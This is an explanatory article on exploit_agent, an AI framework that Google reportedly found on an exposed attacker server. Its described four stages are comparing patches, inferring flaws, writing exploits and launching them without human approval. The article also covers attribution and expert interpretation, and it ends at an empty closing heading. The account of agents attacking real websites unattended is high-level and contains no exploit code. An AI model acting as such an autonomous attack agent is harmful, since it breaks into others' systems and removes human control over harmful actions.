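# exploit_agent, the AI framework for attacking patched software that Google disclosed in November 2026

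## Patches, exploits and Google's reports on attackers' use of AI

exploit_agent is a framework that uses AI to attack web applications whose owners have not yet installed a security update. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the team at Google that tracks attackers, disclosed it on 16 November 2026 in an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), drawing on work with Mandiant, Google's incident response unit. According to GTIG, the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each update, inferred which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it, all without human involvement.

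### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or run commands on someone else's server. Many flaws are coding slips, such as a missing check on what a visitor types into a form, but others are mistakes of reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes one in a popular web-based administration tool. The developer had written a fixed exception into the check for a second login factor, so an intruder who already had a valid password could skip the second step. Such code runs without crashing or showing an error message, and conventional scanning tools can miss the flaw.

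An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to break into a system. An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit for it, and an exploit that looks right may still fail against a real server. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google has complained of a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". It therefore matters whether a source on exploit_agent means that the framework wrote and ran an exploit or that the exploit worked.

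A patch is an update that fixes a flaw, and it protects only the systems on which somebody has installed it. This matters a lot for web applications, which are programs that run on a server and that people use through a browser, such as the publishing system behind a news site. Thousands of organisations may run their own copies of one such program, and the vendor often can't update them all itself. Each operator has to notice the patch, perhaps test it with the server's other software, and find a time to install it. Some operators install it the same evening, while others never do.

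Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before its vendor has a fix, because the vendor has had zero days to respond. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) defines zero-days more narrowly, as flaws unknown to vendors, but a vendor can know of a flaw for weeks before a fix is ready. An n-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a patch, that attackers can still exploit on systems that haven't been updated. The n is the number of days since the flaw became public.

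The same flaw can be a zero-day first and an n-day later. Attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers as zero-days in late August 2026, and a further campaign hit hundreds of organisations after the flaws became public (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). According to GTIG, exploit_agent targeted n-days.

### Why a patch both protects and informs

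A patch fixes a flaw wherever an operator installs it, but releasing it also reveals to everyone, including attackers, that the flaw existed. The vendor usually publishes a notice of which versions need the update and how serious the problem is. Anyone who has the software from before and after the update can also compare the two to see what was fixed, which is called patch comparison. For open-source web applications, both versions are public from the start. Defenders also use patch comparison to check that a fix is complete or to write rules that detect attempts to exploit the old flaw.

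A person studying a security patch knows that the program had a flaw and has a limited amount of material to read, whereas a person hunting for a zero-day may search a large program for weeks without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, describes n-days as flaws that come with code differences, release notes and public research. Riley reports that this is why GTIG believes attackers may find it more efficient to use AI models on n-days than on zero-days.

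The reasoning is plausible, though an n-day, unlike a zero-day, becomes less useful to the attacker with every operator who updates. An attacker who needs three weeks to produce an exploit will find fewer unpatched systems than one who needs a day, so speed matters more here than in a search for unknown flaws. Automation saves labour and also lets the attacker reach more systems before operators patch them.

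Vendors have no good way to avoid this problem. A vendor that withholds a patch leaves every customer exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. If it releases the patch quietly, anyone can still examine the changed code, and the vendor has given customers no reason to install it quickly.

### Models, agents and the human in the loop

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that reads and writes text and code. The most capable ones are called "frontier" models, and customers mostly use them over the internet, through an account or an API key (in effect a password that one program sends to another). "Local" models run on the user's own machines. The difference matters to investigators because a company that hosts a model can see how customers use it and close accounts, as Google does with its own model family, Gemini. A local model may leave no record except on the machine that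 runs it. GTIG found exploit_agent connected to both kinds.

An agent is an LLM set up to work towards a goal by using tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent might start a scan, read the output and rerun the scan if a setting was wrong. A multi-agent framework is software that divides a task among several agents and passes results between them. In one intrusion that GTIG described in September 2026, a group of agents followed instructions in text files to manage scans and resolve errors without continuous human input, according to CyberInsider.

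Several of these frameworks originated in penetration testing, where an organisation has testers attack its own systems to find weak points. Markovic names ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI among the open-source testing frameworks that attackers have adopted. GTIG also covered such tools in the November report, but exploit_agent is a separate framework.

A human in the loop is a person who must direct or approve a step before it happens. A claim that an attack ran without one is therefore informative only if it specifies the steps. Somebody built exploit_agent, gave it access to its models and started it. GTIG claims that no human was in the loop afterwards, when exploit_agent found the flaw and exploited it.

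GTIG found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data during an operation. The server also held other tools, including scripts for installing webshells. A webshell is a hidden script on a hacked web server that lets the attacker return and give commands, so a patch installed after the break-in does not by itself get the intruder out.

### GTIG, Mandiant and the sources of their evidence

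GTIG tracks and labels hacking groups and publishes its findings, including in the AI Threat Tracker, which appears roughly every quarter. Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Its investigators reconstruct what an intruder did from logs and whatever the intruder left behind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group said the May edition drew on Mandiant's incident response work, Gemini, and its own research. CyberInsider lists similar sources for the September edition: Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers, and activity that defences on Google's platforms had detected.

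Incident response gives Mandiant a detailed view of real intrusions, but only those that victims noticed and brought to it. Google can see misuse of Gemini as it happens. In May, for example, GTIG reported that a group it labels UNC2814 had used the model to research flaws in router firmware. These records are good evidence of what attackers wanted to do but weaker evidence of whether they succeeded, and they don't cover attackers who use another company's model or a local one.

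Researchers tracking attackers occasionally find an exposed server that holds an operator's tools, settings and stolen data. The exploit_agent finding is based on such a discovery. These servers provide unusually rich evidence, but they over-represent operators careless enough to leave a server open.

GTIG also infers AI use from the style of code. In May it had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to find a zero-day and write the exploit, partly because the script was full of tutorial-like explanations and contained an invented severity score. It did not believe that the model was Gemini. Style is much weaker evidence of AI use than the November find, which was the framework itself, with its connections to the models still in the configuration.

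Google advertises its own security products alongside these findings. On the day of the November report it published a companion post, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), whose summary promotes Google AI Threat Defense. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, an article for The Hill, reports that this product combines Gemini and other frontier models with technology from the cloud-security company Wiz, an automated patching tool called CodeMender and Mandiant's expertise. In the same article John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defense", the kind of product Google sells.

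Google has a second interest because it sells models that attackers misuse. It benefits if readers believe that attackers used another company's models.

Neither interest is a reason to think that GTIG misdescribed what was on the server, and Mandiant's business depends on clients trusting its accounts of break-ins. They are better reasons to be cautious about the framing, particularly the talk of eras and thresholds. The news accounts of 16 and 17 November do not settle the matter. Otto, Riley, Markovic and Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, all base their descriptions of exploit_agent on what Google published, so the four articles count as one source.

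### The reports of 2026

The series began before 2026. GTIG wrote the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 as an update to an analysis from January of that year, and reported in it that attackers had moved past using AI for mere productivity and were deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 covered the last quarter of 2025. Five further reports lead up to the disclosure of exploit_agent, the last of them containing it:

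- 11 May 2026: *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access*, with the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believed an attacker had developed with AI.
- 8 September 2026: *From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI*, on attackers' move to agents, including a mass theft of login credentials built and launched in under six hours.
- 30 September 2026: *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a statistical study of how AI is changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws.
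- 30 October 2026: *ARTEX and Friends*, written with Mandiant, on intrusions that used agentic penetration-testing frameworks and on how to defend against them.
- 16 November 2026: *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, the report that disclosed exploit_agent.

The reports of 11 May, 8 September and 16 November are editions of the AI Threat Tracker. GTIG published the other two separately. Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor wrote the November edition. Vanderlee also co-wrote the statistical study, and Blum and Mainor worked on the ARTEX report, so the November claims come largely from people who had spent the autumn working on the same material.

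Riley notes that, as of the September edition, GTIG had yet to see anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets. Ten weeks later, GTIG reported that it had seen this happen.

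## What was on the exposed server and what the framework did

### How Google came upon the server

GTIG based its account of exploit_agent on one staging server whose operator had left it exposed. In security research, "exposed" usually means that outsiders can reach a machine's files over the internet without a password. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes the server as left without protection.

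In a separate case of such exposure in July 2026, the security company Hunt.io found three open directories, folders whose contents any visitor can list, on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), Hunt.io's account of the case, describes exploit code, webshells and scripts containing stolen credentials. The directories also let Hunt.io watch an AI agent as it mapped a government ministry's network on its own. Hunt.io dated the discovery to 9–13 July, notified the Thai authorities on 15 July and held back publication for seven days.

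The press accounts of exploit_agent contain no comparable details. They don't explain when or how Google found the server. Google's researchers may have come across it while scanning the internet, or Mandiant may have traced it from a victim's network. If Mandiant started from a victim, it would also have the victim's logs and could check whether an attack launched from the server had succeeded. A scan would have given Google only the operator's records.

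GTIG probably reached its conclusion about exploit_agent between 8 September and 16 November. It placed the activity in the past quarter, and its 8 September edition had not yet reported any such attack. It could have found the server earlier and needed time to work through the files.

### What the server held

The server hosted exploit_agent, which was connected to several frontier and local LLMs. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that the framework let its operator combine models running locally with models from external AI providers. These connections show that the framework could call the models, but not how often it did so or which model did which part of the work.

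The operator probably chose the name exploit_agent, although Otto writes that Google's researchers "dubbed" the system that. Markovic quotes a comment in a configuration file that describes the models' keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". The word "pilot" suggests that the operator regarded the framework as a trial.

The remaining contents fall into these groups:

- data stolen from victims
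- scripts for reconnaissance inside networks, which tell an intruder what other machines and accounts are within reach
- scripts for guessing passwords by trying many of them
- scripts for installing webshells, and for removing webshells that rival attackers had planted

Otto, Matthews and Information Age all list reconnaissance scripts, but Riley and Markovic do not. None of these accounts suggests that the scripts used AI. They are ordinary tools for breaking into servers and keeping access to them.

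Password guessing can get an attacker into a system that has no software flaw, if someone has chosen a weak password. The reconnaissance and webshell scripts are for use after a break-in. Removing a rival's webshell gives the attacker sole use of the server and perhaps makes the owner less likely to notice something wrong. An operator who keeps a script for this presumably expects to reach servers that others have already hacked, which is reasonable for anyone attacking n-days because every other attacker can read the same patches.

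The operator therefore had tools for more stages of an intrusion than exploit_agent is known to have covered. A script for installing webshells shows that the operator had the means to install them, but confirming that any were installed would require logs or access to a victim's server. The stolen data is stronger evidence of an intrusion, because somebody must have broken in somewhere to get it.

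### The four stages

Google's description of how exploit_agent worked, as the press accounts relay it, has four stages:

1. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement.
2. It inferred from the difference which flaw the patch had fixed.
3. It drafted an exploit for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit.

Google described all four as automatic. GTIG wrote that attackers had used LLM frameworks to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with no human in the loop. Riley adds that the comparison ran continuously, so nobody had to start it for each patch, and that the framework executed its drafts automatically. Information Age says most explicitly that once exploit_agent had identified a flaw, it could launch an attack without approval or further instructions. A cautious operator would have put a human check at this point, since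 a failed or badly aimed exploit can alert the target.

Some accounts describe less autonomy than GTIG does. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, writes that the system could link these operations with "limited" human intervention. Matthews describes it as attempting attacks "without a hacker directing each step", which would also fit a system in which a person approved the last step. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so GTIG's own sentence, which rules out such a person in discovery or exploitation, is the better guide to what Google claims.

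The four stages leave out much of what an attack requires. The published descriptions don't explain who chose the web applications that exploit_agent watched, how it found websites still running the old version, or who decided which of them to attack. A person could have supplied a list of targets at the start, and GTIG's statement about the human in the loop would still be true. The descriptions also stop when the exploit runs, but an intruder who wants data still has to find it and copy it out.

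Otto writes of an attack "run end-to-end by artificial intelligence" with no human at any stage of the intrusion, which goes further than the sentence he quotes. The server held scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, but no account states that exploit_agent ran them. Lazzaroni opens with AI systems that can find flaws, enter computers and steal data without human intervention at each step. He is introducing several systems from Google's report together, and Google does not include theft among the stages it attributes to exploit_agent.

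Drafting and running an exploit doesn't show that it works, but several writers also add that these exploits did. Information Age writes that the AI would develop "working exploits", and *L'ère des attaques autonomes est arrivée*, on the French site Developpez.com, uses the equivalent phrase "exploits opérationnels". Matthews is more careful, writing that the software "could then attempt" to exploit the weaknesses.

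### Whether exploit_agent broke in and took the data

The available accounts support the claim that somebody used exploit_agent against real targets, since GTIG treated the find as overturning its September statement about attacks in the wild. The phrase "real attacks" in the title of Arghire (2026), *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, is therefore reasonable if failed attempts count as attacks.

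The best evidence that attacks using exploit_agent succeeded is a remark by Kelli Vanderlee, the senior GTIG analyst who co-wrote the report. She told Information Age that the report describes the first case GTIG had identified of an attacker using LLMs to automate three things: finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit code, and "the exploitation of the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The most natural reading is that the attacker got in, but "to gain" can also express a purpose, and Vanderlee did not name an organisation or give a number of victims in the remarks that Information Age published.

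Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology whom Information Age also interviewed, made the weaker claim that the system could start from a published fix and arrive at "an attempted break-in". He was interpreting Google's findings, and his remark is not independent evidence that the attempts failed. It does show that a specialist could take those findings as evidence of a capability and an attempt without assuming that a break-in succeeded.

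Riley, Markovic and Matthews all place the stolen data on the same server as exploit_agent, but none of them writes that the framework obtained it. Riley writes that the data was "sitting on the same server", Markovic places it "alongside" the scripts, and Matthews reports that researchers "also found" it there.

The data could have reached the server in other ways. The operator could have guessed a password, entered through a webshell from an earlier break-in, or used an exploit written by a person. Attackers also use staging servers for storage, so the data could have come from an operation run from a different machine. If exploit_agent really was a pilot, the operator may well have been stealing data by older methods before starting it, but this is only a hint, since a pilot can also succeed.

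Investigators could test the connection by looking for a record of exploit_agent running an exploit against a particular website, followed by files from that website appearing on the server. They could also check whether the victim had been running an unpatched version of an application that the framework had analysed. Google may have done this, and Vanderlee's remark would make more sense if it had. But the accounts of the report contain no such match, so the public record leaves open whether exploit_agent or some other tool obtained the data.

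### The French websites

GTIG inferred from what it calls victim telemetry that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Telemetry generally means data that systems record automatically about their activity, such as connection logs. Information Age reports that the telemetry was on the server, and Otto refers to "victim data on the staging server", but neither describes the data further.

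The inference depends a lot on what this data was. A log of websites the operator's tools had contacted would show whom the operator was trying to attack, while records copied from inside a website's systems would show whom the operator had attacked successfully. GTIG's statement that the telemetry "suggests" an interest fits either case. The statement also covers the operator's interests as a whole, so the French websites could have been targets of the password-guessing scripts, not exploit_agent.

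Material on an attacker's own machine is fairly good evidence of targeting, and more direct than guessing at targets from, say, the language of a phishing message. Popular web applications have users in many countries, so a concentration on one country and three sectors suggests that somebody chose the targets. The same pattern could arise with little choice if the operator started from a ready-made list of French sites or an application that French publishers and schools happen to favour. The server may also reflect only one of several campaigns. Riley said the operator was "most interested" in these websites, which does not rule out targets elsewhere.

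Some French coverage made a stronger claim than this interest. On 17 November, Lazzaroni stayed close to Google's account, writing that traces suggested French sites had been targeted. *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* (Bayard, 2026), published the same day, reported that the hackers had attacked French websites. On 23 November, Loupia returned to the weaker claim that the hackers were mainly interested in French sites.

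By 3 December the claim had become much stronger. *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026), an article for the Journal de l'Économie, introduces the story with an AI that hacked French sites without human involvement. This combines findings that Google reported separately. GTIG claimed that exploit_agent needed no human to find and exploit flaws. GTIG also found stolen data on the same server and inferred that the operator was interested in French websites. Leclerc's version requires assuming that the stolen data came from the French websites and that exploit_agent took it.

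Leclerc's headline also says the hackers abandoned the AI, which may be a misunderstanding of "exposed". An operator can leave a server unprotected while using it every day, as the agent that Hunt.io found running shows, and nothing in the other accounts indicates that this operator had abandoned the AI.

### What Google has not disclosed

Google may have ordinary reasons for withholding details. Mandiant's clients expect confidentiality, and a list of the flaws that exploit_agent attacked would point other attackers to websites that are still unpatched. The gaps described below are gaps in the press coverage. Google's report is long, with a stated reading time of 32 minutes, and may include details that reporters left out.

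- **Successful break-ins.** Matthews states that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system. The figure of hundreds of organisations that appears in some of the same articles belongs to the PaperCut campaign, a separate case.
- **Victims' names.** The accounts name none. They give only a country and three sectors, and these describe the operator's apparent interests, which may not match the list of people whose data was on the server.
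- **Flaws attacked.** The accounts speak of "popular web applications" without naming one. They do name PaperCut and two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, but in connection with other findings in Google's report.
- **Models used.** Google has let it be known that there were several, some frontier and some local. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the November edition as covering misuse of "Gemini and other non-Google tools", which doesn't settle whether exploit_agent was connected to Gemini. The coverage relays no statement about Gemini like the one GTIG made on the zero-day exploit in May, and given Google's interest in the answer, this is a gap worth filling.
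- **Period of operation.** The accounts date Google's observation to the past quarter. They don't report when the operator set up exploit_agent, how long it ran or how many patches it processed. Without these figures, nobody outside Google can tell whether it attacked websites for months or for an afternoon.
- **What became of the server.** The coverage does not report whether anyone took it offline, whether Google warned the victims or the French authorities, or whether the AI providers cancelled the keys in the configuration file. Nor does it establish whether the operator had copies of exploit_agent running elsewhere.

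## What the Russian-language comments show about the operator

Google has not named the person or group behind exploit_agent. The only public clues to the operator's identity are an apparent interest in French websites and a few Russian comments that GTIG found in the framework's files.

### The comments and the configuration file

A configuration file holds the settings a program reads when it starts, such as which database to connect to, so people can change how the program behaves without editing its code. Programmers leave notes called comments in code and configuration files to explain a setting or warn the next person about something. The computer ignores comments, so anyone can reword, translate or delete them without breaking the program.

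The Russian-language comments concern the API keys for exploit_agent's models. Use of a key is charged to its account, so anyone who holds the key can spend that account's money. Attackers who stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used up credits worth about $600,000 (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026).

The press accounts quote two passages, both in English translation:

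- Markovic quotes a label describing the LLM keys as being "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)".
- Riley quotes an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat".

Information Age credits the translation to Google. The two passages may come from a single note, since Otto combines them when he describes an instruction in a configuration file to enter keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. He also writes of Russian comments in the operation's code "including a configuration file", which implies that GTIG saw others elsewhere, but none of the accounts quotes any.

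Galkin (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, writes that the attackers used Russian in their "documentation", but he probably means the same comments. None of the coverage reproduces a manual, design notes or code for exploit_agent. A manual in Russian would be much better evidence of a Russian-speaking developer than comments, because someone would have had to write pages of Russian for people who needed to read it. The newspaper Kommersant (2026), relaying an article in Politico, says only that the attackers used Russian in the configuration file to set up the keys.

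### Where the name came from

The name exploit_agent appears in the comment that Markovic quotes, so it was in the operator's file before Google read it. Otto's word "dubbed" implies that Google invented the name, as security companies often do, but Otto may have meant "called", the word that Markovic and Riley use.

The underscore in the name also suggests that a programmer chose it. Names in code usually can't contain spaces, so programmers often join words with underscores, while an analyst making up a name for a report would have little reason to. Programmers all over the world use English names in their code, so the English name isn't evidence of the programmer's native language.

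Otto could still be partly right. The operator may have used "exploit_agent" for one component, perhaps the agent that drafted the exploits, and Google may have applied the name to the whole framework. No source reports this, and the published comments fit either possibility.

### Google's wording and the headlines

Information Age reports that the comments suggest a Russian-speaking attacker "may have" developed the framework, operated it, or both. Otto notes that the researchers did not name a group or a state.

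GTIG pointed to specific countries elsewhere in the same report. Markovic mentions suspected Chinese espionage groups among those experimenting with AI attack tools, and Riley mentions a suspected North Korean group that used fake recruiter profiles. GTIG was therefore probably cautious about exploit_agent because it lacked comparable evidence, although it could also be withholding evidence while an investigation continues.

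Many headlines and opening lines were less careful:

- **"Russian-speaking hackers".** Otto's headline has Google saying that such hackers ran the attack, without the "may have". The plural is also a guess, because one person could have written the comments and run the server.
- **Russian-speaking developers.** The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* opens by stating as fact that Russian-speaking hackers developed the tool. Google had left open whether the Russian speaker was the developer or the operator.
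- **"Russians".** Gonçalves (2026), in *Primeiro "sem intervenção humana"*, an article on a Portuguese business site, attributes the attack to "russos" in the headline, which turns a language into a nationality.
- **"Russian AI bots".** Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, gives the software itself a nationality. The site's description of the accompanying picture is "Google, Putin", which hints at the Russian state.

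Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* is closer to Google's position. Its summary describes language clues that "suggested a Russian-speaking operator".

### What the comments say about the people involved

Even proof that the operator spoke Russian would not establish the operator's country or whether the operator was a government hacker or a criminal. Roughly 250 million people speak Russian, many of them in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany. CloudSEK, a security company, describes a Russian-speaking access broker, a criminal who sells access to hacked networks. This broker also used an autonomous agent framework built for penetration testing. The operator of exploit_agent could be in a similar business, though no source connects the two.

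The comments may be better evidence about their intended reader than about their author. Whoever wrote "right here, not in the chat" expected the person entering the keys to understand Russian. That person may have been the author, a colleague or a customer who had bought the framework. The developer and the operator could therefore be different people, which is consistent with Google's wording, "developed or operated".

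Perhaps neither the operator nor any colleague knew Russian. Attackers copy one another's tools, comments included. For example, the broker's collection included a modified version of a Russian-language scanning script, according to CloudSEK. The operator could have taken exploit_agent from a Russian-speaking developer, left the comments unchanged, and read them with a translation program. The word "pilot" makes this somewhat less likely, because it reads like a note by someone running their own trial.

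#### Comments that an LLM may have written

Comments are among the things LLMs write most readily. The security blog HackingPassion mentions the tutorial-like comments first in its account of what gave the attackers away in the May 2026 zero-day case.

The instruction about the chat may have a similar origin, though no source suggests this. People who build software with an AI assistant work in a chat window, and a well-designed assistant will warn them not to paste secret keys there. It might well repeat the warning in a configuration file it has just created. If that happened here, the assistant wrote the comment, and "the chat" is the operator's conversation with it.

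"The chat" could also be a group chat between the operator and colleagues running the operation together, or a chat window in exploit_agent itself. The published fragments are too short to tell which reading is right.

If an LLM did write the comments, they would still be some evidence that the operator speaks Russian, since LLMs usually reply in the user's language. But investigators could not judge the operator's own Russian from the quality of the comments. An operator who wanted to mislead investigators could also easily have asked the LLM to write the comments in Russian.

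#### What "pilot" and "auto-exploitation" add

The word "pilot" suggests a trial, and the operator may have set these keys aside for it, perhaps to track its cost. But people often forget to update comments, so the label could have stayed in the file long after the trial became routine use. It therefore doesn't show how old the framework is or how much the operator had used it by the time Google found the server.

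If the translation "for auto-exploitation" is accurate, somebody set up the keys so that models could carry out attacks automatically. This supports Google's account of what the framework was for, but it doesn't show how well the framework worked.

### When attackers planted Russian in their malware

Attackers have used Russian as a disguise before. In early 2017, researchers at the British defence company BAE Systems examined malware linked to attacks on banks in Poland and other countries. The attackers had hacked the website of Poland's financial regulator to infect selected visitors. Some of the malware contained commands in Russian, spelled in Latin letters, so an analyst might easily have concluded that Russian speakers had written it.

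The post *Lazarus' False Flag Malware* concluded that the Russian text was probably a decoy and linked the malware to Lazarus, a group that the US government attributes to North Korea. Mistakes in the Russian were part of the evidence. The malware's developers wrote "client" as "kliyent", which matches an online translator's pronunciation guide, whereas a Russian speaker would normally write "klient". Other words were translated so poorly that their meaning changed.

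Readers who have only the English quotations can't check exploit_agent's Russian comments for mistakes, although Google's analysts can. Fluent Russian would also be weaker evidence that the operator speaks the language than it was in 2017, because an LLM can now write it for someone who doesn't.

A configuration file is an odd place to plant a false clue. Attackers can expect investigators to read malware left on victims' computers, but this file was on the attacker's own server, and Google saw it only because that server was exposed. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the exposure than a deliberate act, and the comments look like practical notes about where to put the keys. The public evidence doesn't rule out planted comments, but it gives no particular reason to suspect them. Most likely, at least one person who built or used this copy of exploit_agent could read Russian.

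### Evidence that would support naming a group

Analysts usually match several independent traces to earlier intrusions before they name a group. Mandiant tracks related activity under a provisional label beginning with UNC, for "uncategorized", until it knows enough to classify the people behind it. The press accounts don't report even a provisional label for the operator of exploit_agent.

The API keys may be more useful for identifying the operator than the comments beside them. An AI company can look up which account a key belongs to, how the customer paid and which internet addresses sent the requests. It may also have kept the prompts, which could show what language the operator used over weeks of work. If a key was stolen, the account would belong to a victim such as METR, but the addresses could still help trace the thief.

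Logs on the server could help too. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, investigated an attacker whose AI agent had accidentally exposed its files by starting a file server. The researchers learned from session logs and configuration files which agent and model the attacker mainly used, and something about the targets. Similar logs from exploit_agent might include instructions the operator typed. Analysts often use working hours to guess an attacker's time zone, but those would be less helpful here because an automated framework can run all night.

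A link to a known group would be stronger if the same server, internet domain or privately made webshell had appeared in one of that group's earlier intrusions. Open-source tools are weak evidence because anyone can download them. What happened to the stolen data might also indicate a motive. An offer to sell it on a criminal forum would suggest a criminal, although some government hackers also steal for profit.

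Attributing the operation to the Russian state would require evidence linking it to a particular agency, such as payments, orders or an operator who worked there. Prosecutors and intelligence services can sometimes obtain such evidence, but a security company examining an exposed server would rarely find it.

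## How Google and outside experts interpret the find

Google's staff interpret exploit_agent in two ways. One is that attackers have crossed a threshold, because software now does work that a person used to direct. The other is that attackers break in much as they always have, only faster and against more targets. An obvious objection, given the gaps in the public record, is that Google has published too little to support its headline, but no named security researcher appears to have published this objection by early December 2026.

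### The case that attackers have crossed a threshold

Google put this reading most strongly in the statement that accompanied the report: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Mancini reports that, in the same statement, Google also asked readers to imagine a hacker who never eats, sleeps or gets tired. The underlying argument is about labour. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled person's time, and attackers have a limited number of such people, so they had to choose which patches were worth the effort. If software can do the whole job, the main limit is how much the attacker can spend on running models.

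Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the new findings were a significant escalation from the case GTIG disclosed in May, because this attacker had automated the exploitation too. In the May case, a person still had to launch the attack. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker in that case planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery of it may have prevented the attack.

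Vanderlee also spoke of a "critical inflection point for defenders". She said agents now try several routes into a system, fix their own errors and reach their goals "in seconds and minutes". Otto connects the inflection point with exploit_agent, but Information Age quotes her remark after describing the PaperCut campaign, in which attackers used LLMs to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. She was probably describing attackers' use of agents in general. If so, the threshold interpretation does not depend on exploit_agent alone, and "seconds and minutes" is not a measurement of exploit_agent's speed.

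Mancini reports that GTIG's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" on Google's scale, in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is consistent with the claim that exploit_agent had no human in the loop, since somebody still had to build the framework and start it. But a reader who saw only Google's slogan would probably not expect the current stage to include a human operator.

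### Google's forecast

GTIG considers it "highly likely" that attackers will continue to use such frameworks against organisations around the world. Otto quotes its three reasons: the low barrier to entry, the ease of adding new exploits and the potential for "massive scaling".

The quotation doesn't make clear which frameworks GTIG meant. The first two reasons fit open-source penetration-testing tools such as ARTEX better than they fit exploit_agent. Anyone can download those tools, whereas no source reports a public release of exploit_agent. Ease of adding exploits also matters less for a framework that writes its own. The third reason fits both. The forecast is therefore good evidence that GTIG expects more attacks using agents, but weaker evidence that it expects many attackers to run something like exploit_agent soon.

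Markovic quotes a longer-range prediction from GTIG that the operations will involve fewer people and become stealthier and more sophisticated as the tools and models improve. GTIG gave no date in the passages that reporters quoted, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

### The case that only speed and scale are new

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, played down the novelty of the methods in Google's own announcement. Matthews reports him saying that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. exploit_agent fits this description well because it attacked n-days, and people compared patches by hand long before LLMs existed.

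Google takes the same view in the report. In a passage quoted by Markovic, it says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gives stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples. Google considers the frameworks new in how fast they can exploit such weaknesses and how many systems they can reach. In *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, Kidwai (2026) also finds the formula "pretty much the same", though he is describing tools like ARTEX, for which a person still sets the target and objective.

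In September, Hultquist told reporters that one could assume all attackers were using AI and that "their operations have benefited", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His November comments were about what attackers use it for.

Craig Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets. He said smaller criminal groups, including ransomware crews, benefit because AI lowers the cost of work they might once have needed a specialist to do. He compared this with phishing services, where AI already lets customers with little technical skill tailor their own campaigns.

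The first half of Costello's view fits GTIG's finding that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". That is a problem for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email unnoticed for two years, but less of a problem for a criminal who wants to hit as many unpatched websites as possible before their owners update them. States are interested in automation too, however. Markovic reports evidence that one China-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

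The second half is plausible, but exploit_agent is not a good example of it. Whoever built it could connect several models and get them to work through a chain of tasks, which suggests a fairly capable programmer. Small groups without such a programmer would benefit only if they could buy, copy or download the framework.

Townsend (2026) reported a bolder claim in September, in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. That claim conflicts with Costello's only if "reach" means skill. A small group with agents might be able to attack as many organisations as a state can but still be unable to stay hidden inside a well-defended one.

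### How far the two readings are compatible

Google's experts disagree about exploit_agent much less than they appear to. Hultquist says the attack method is old, and Vanderlee says software now carries it out. Both can be right, and the report Vanderlee co-wrote makes both points.

They disagree more about how much has changed. Vanderlee told Information Age that the acceleration "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics", which is hard to reconcile with "just" greater speed and scale. But speed can change the outcome even when every step stays the same. If a website's operator installs patches ten days after their release, an exploit that takes three weeks to write comes too late, but one that takes a day leaves the site exposed for nine days. Costello similarly says that such attacks could "shorten the time organisations have to respond".

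Hultquist's wording still fits exploit_agent better because it implies no more than Google has described. "Era" suggests that autonomous attacks are already common, but Google has reported only one framework that found and exploited flaws without human intervention.

### Whether the public evidence supports the headline

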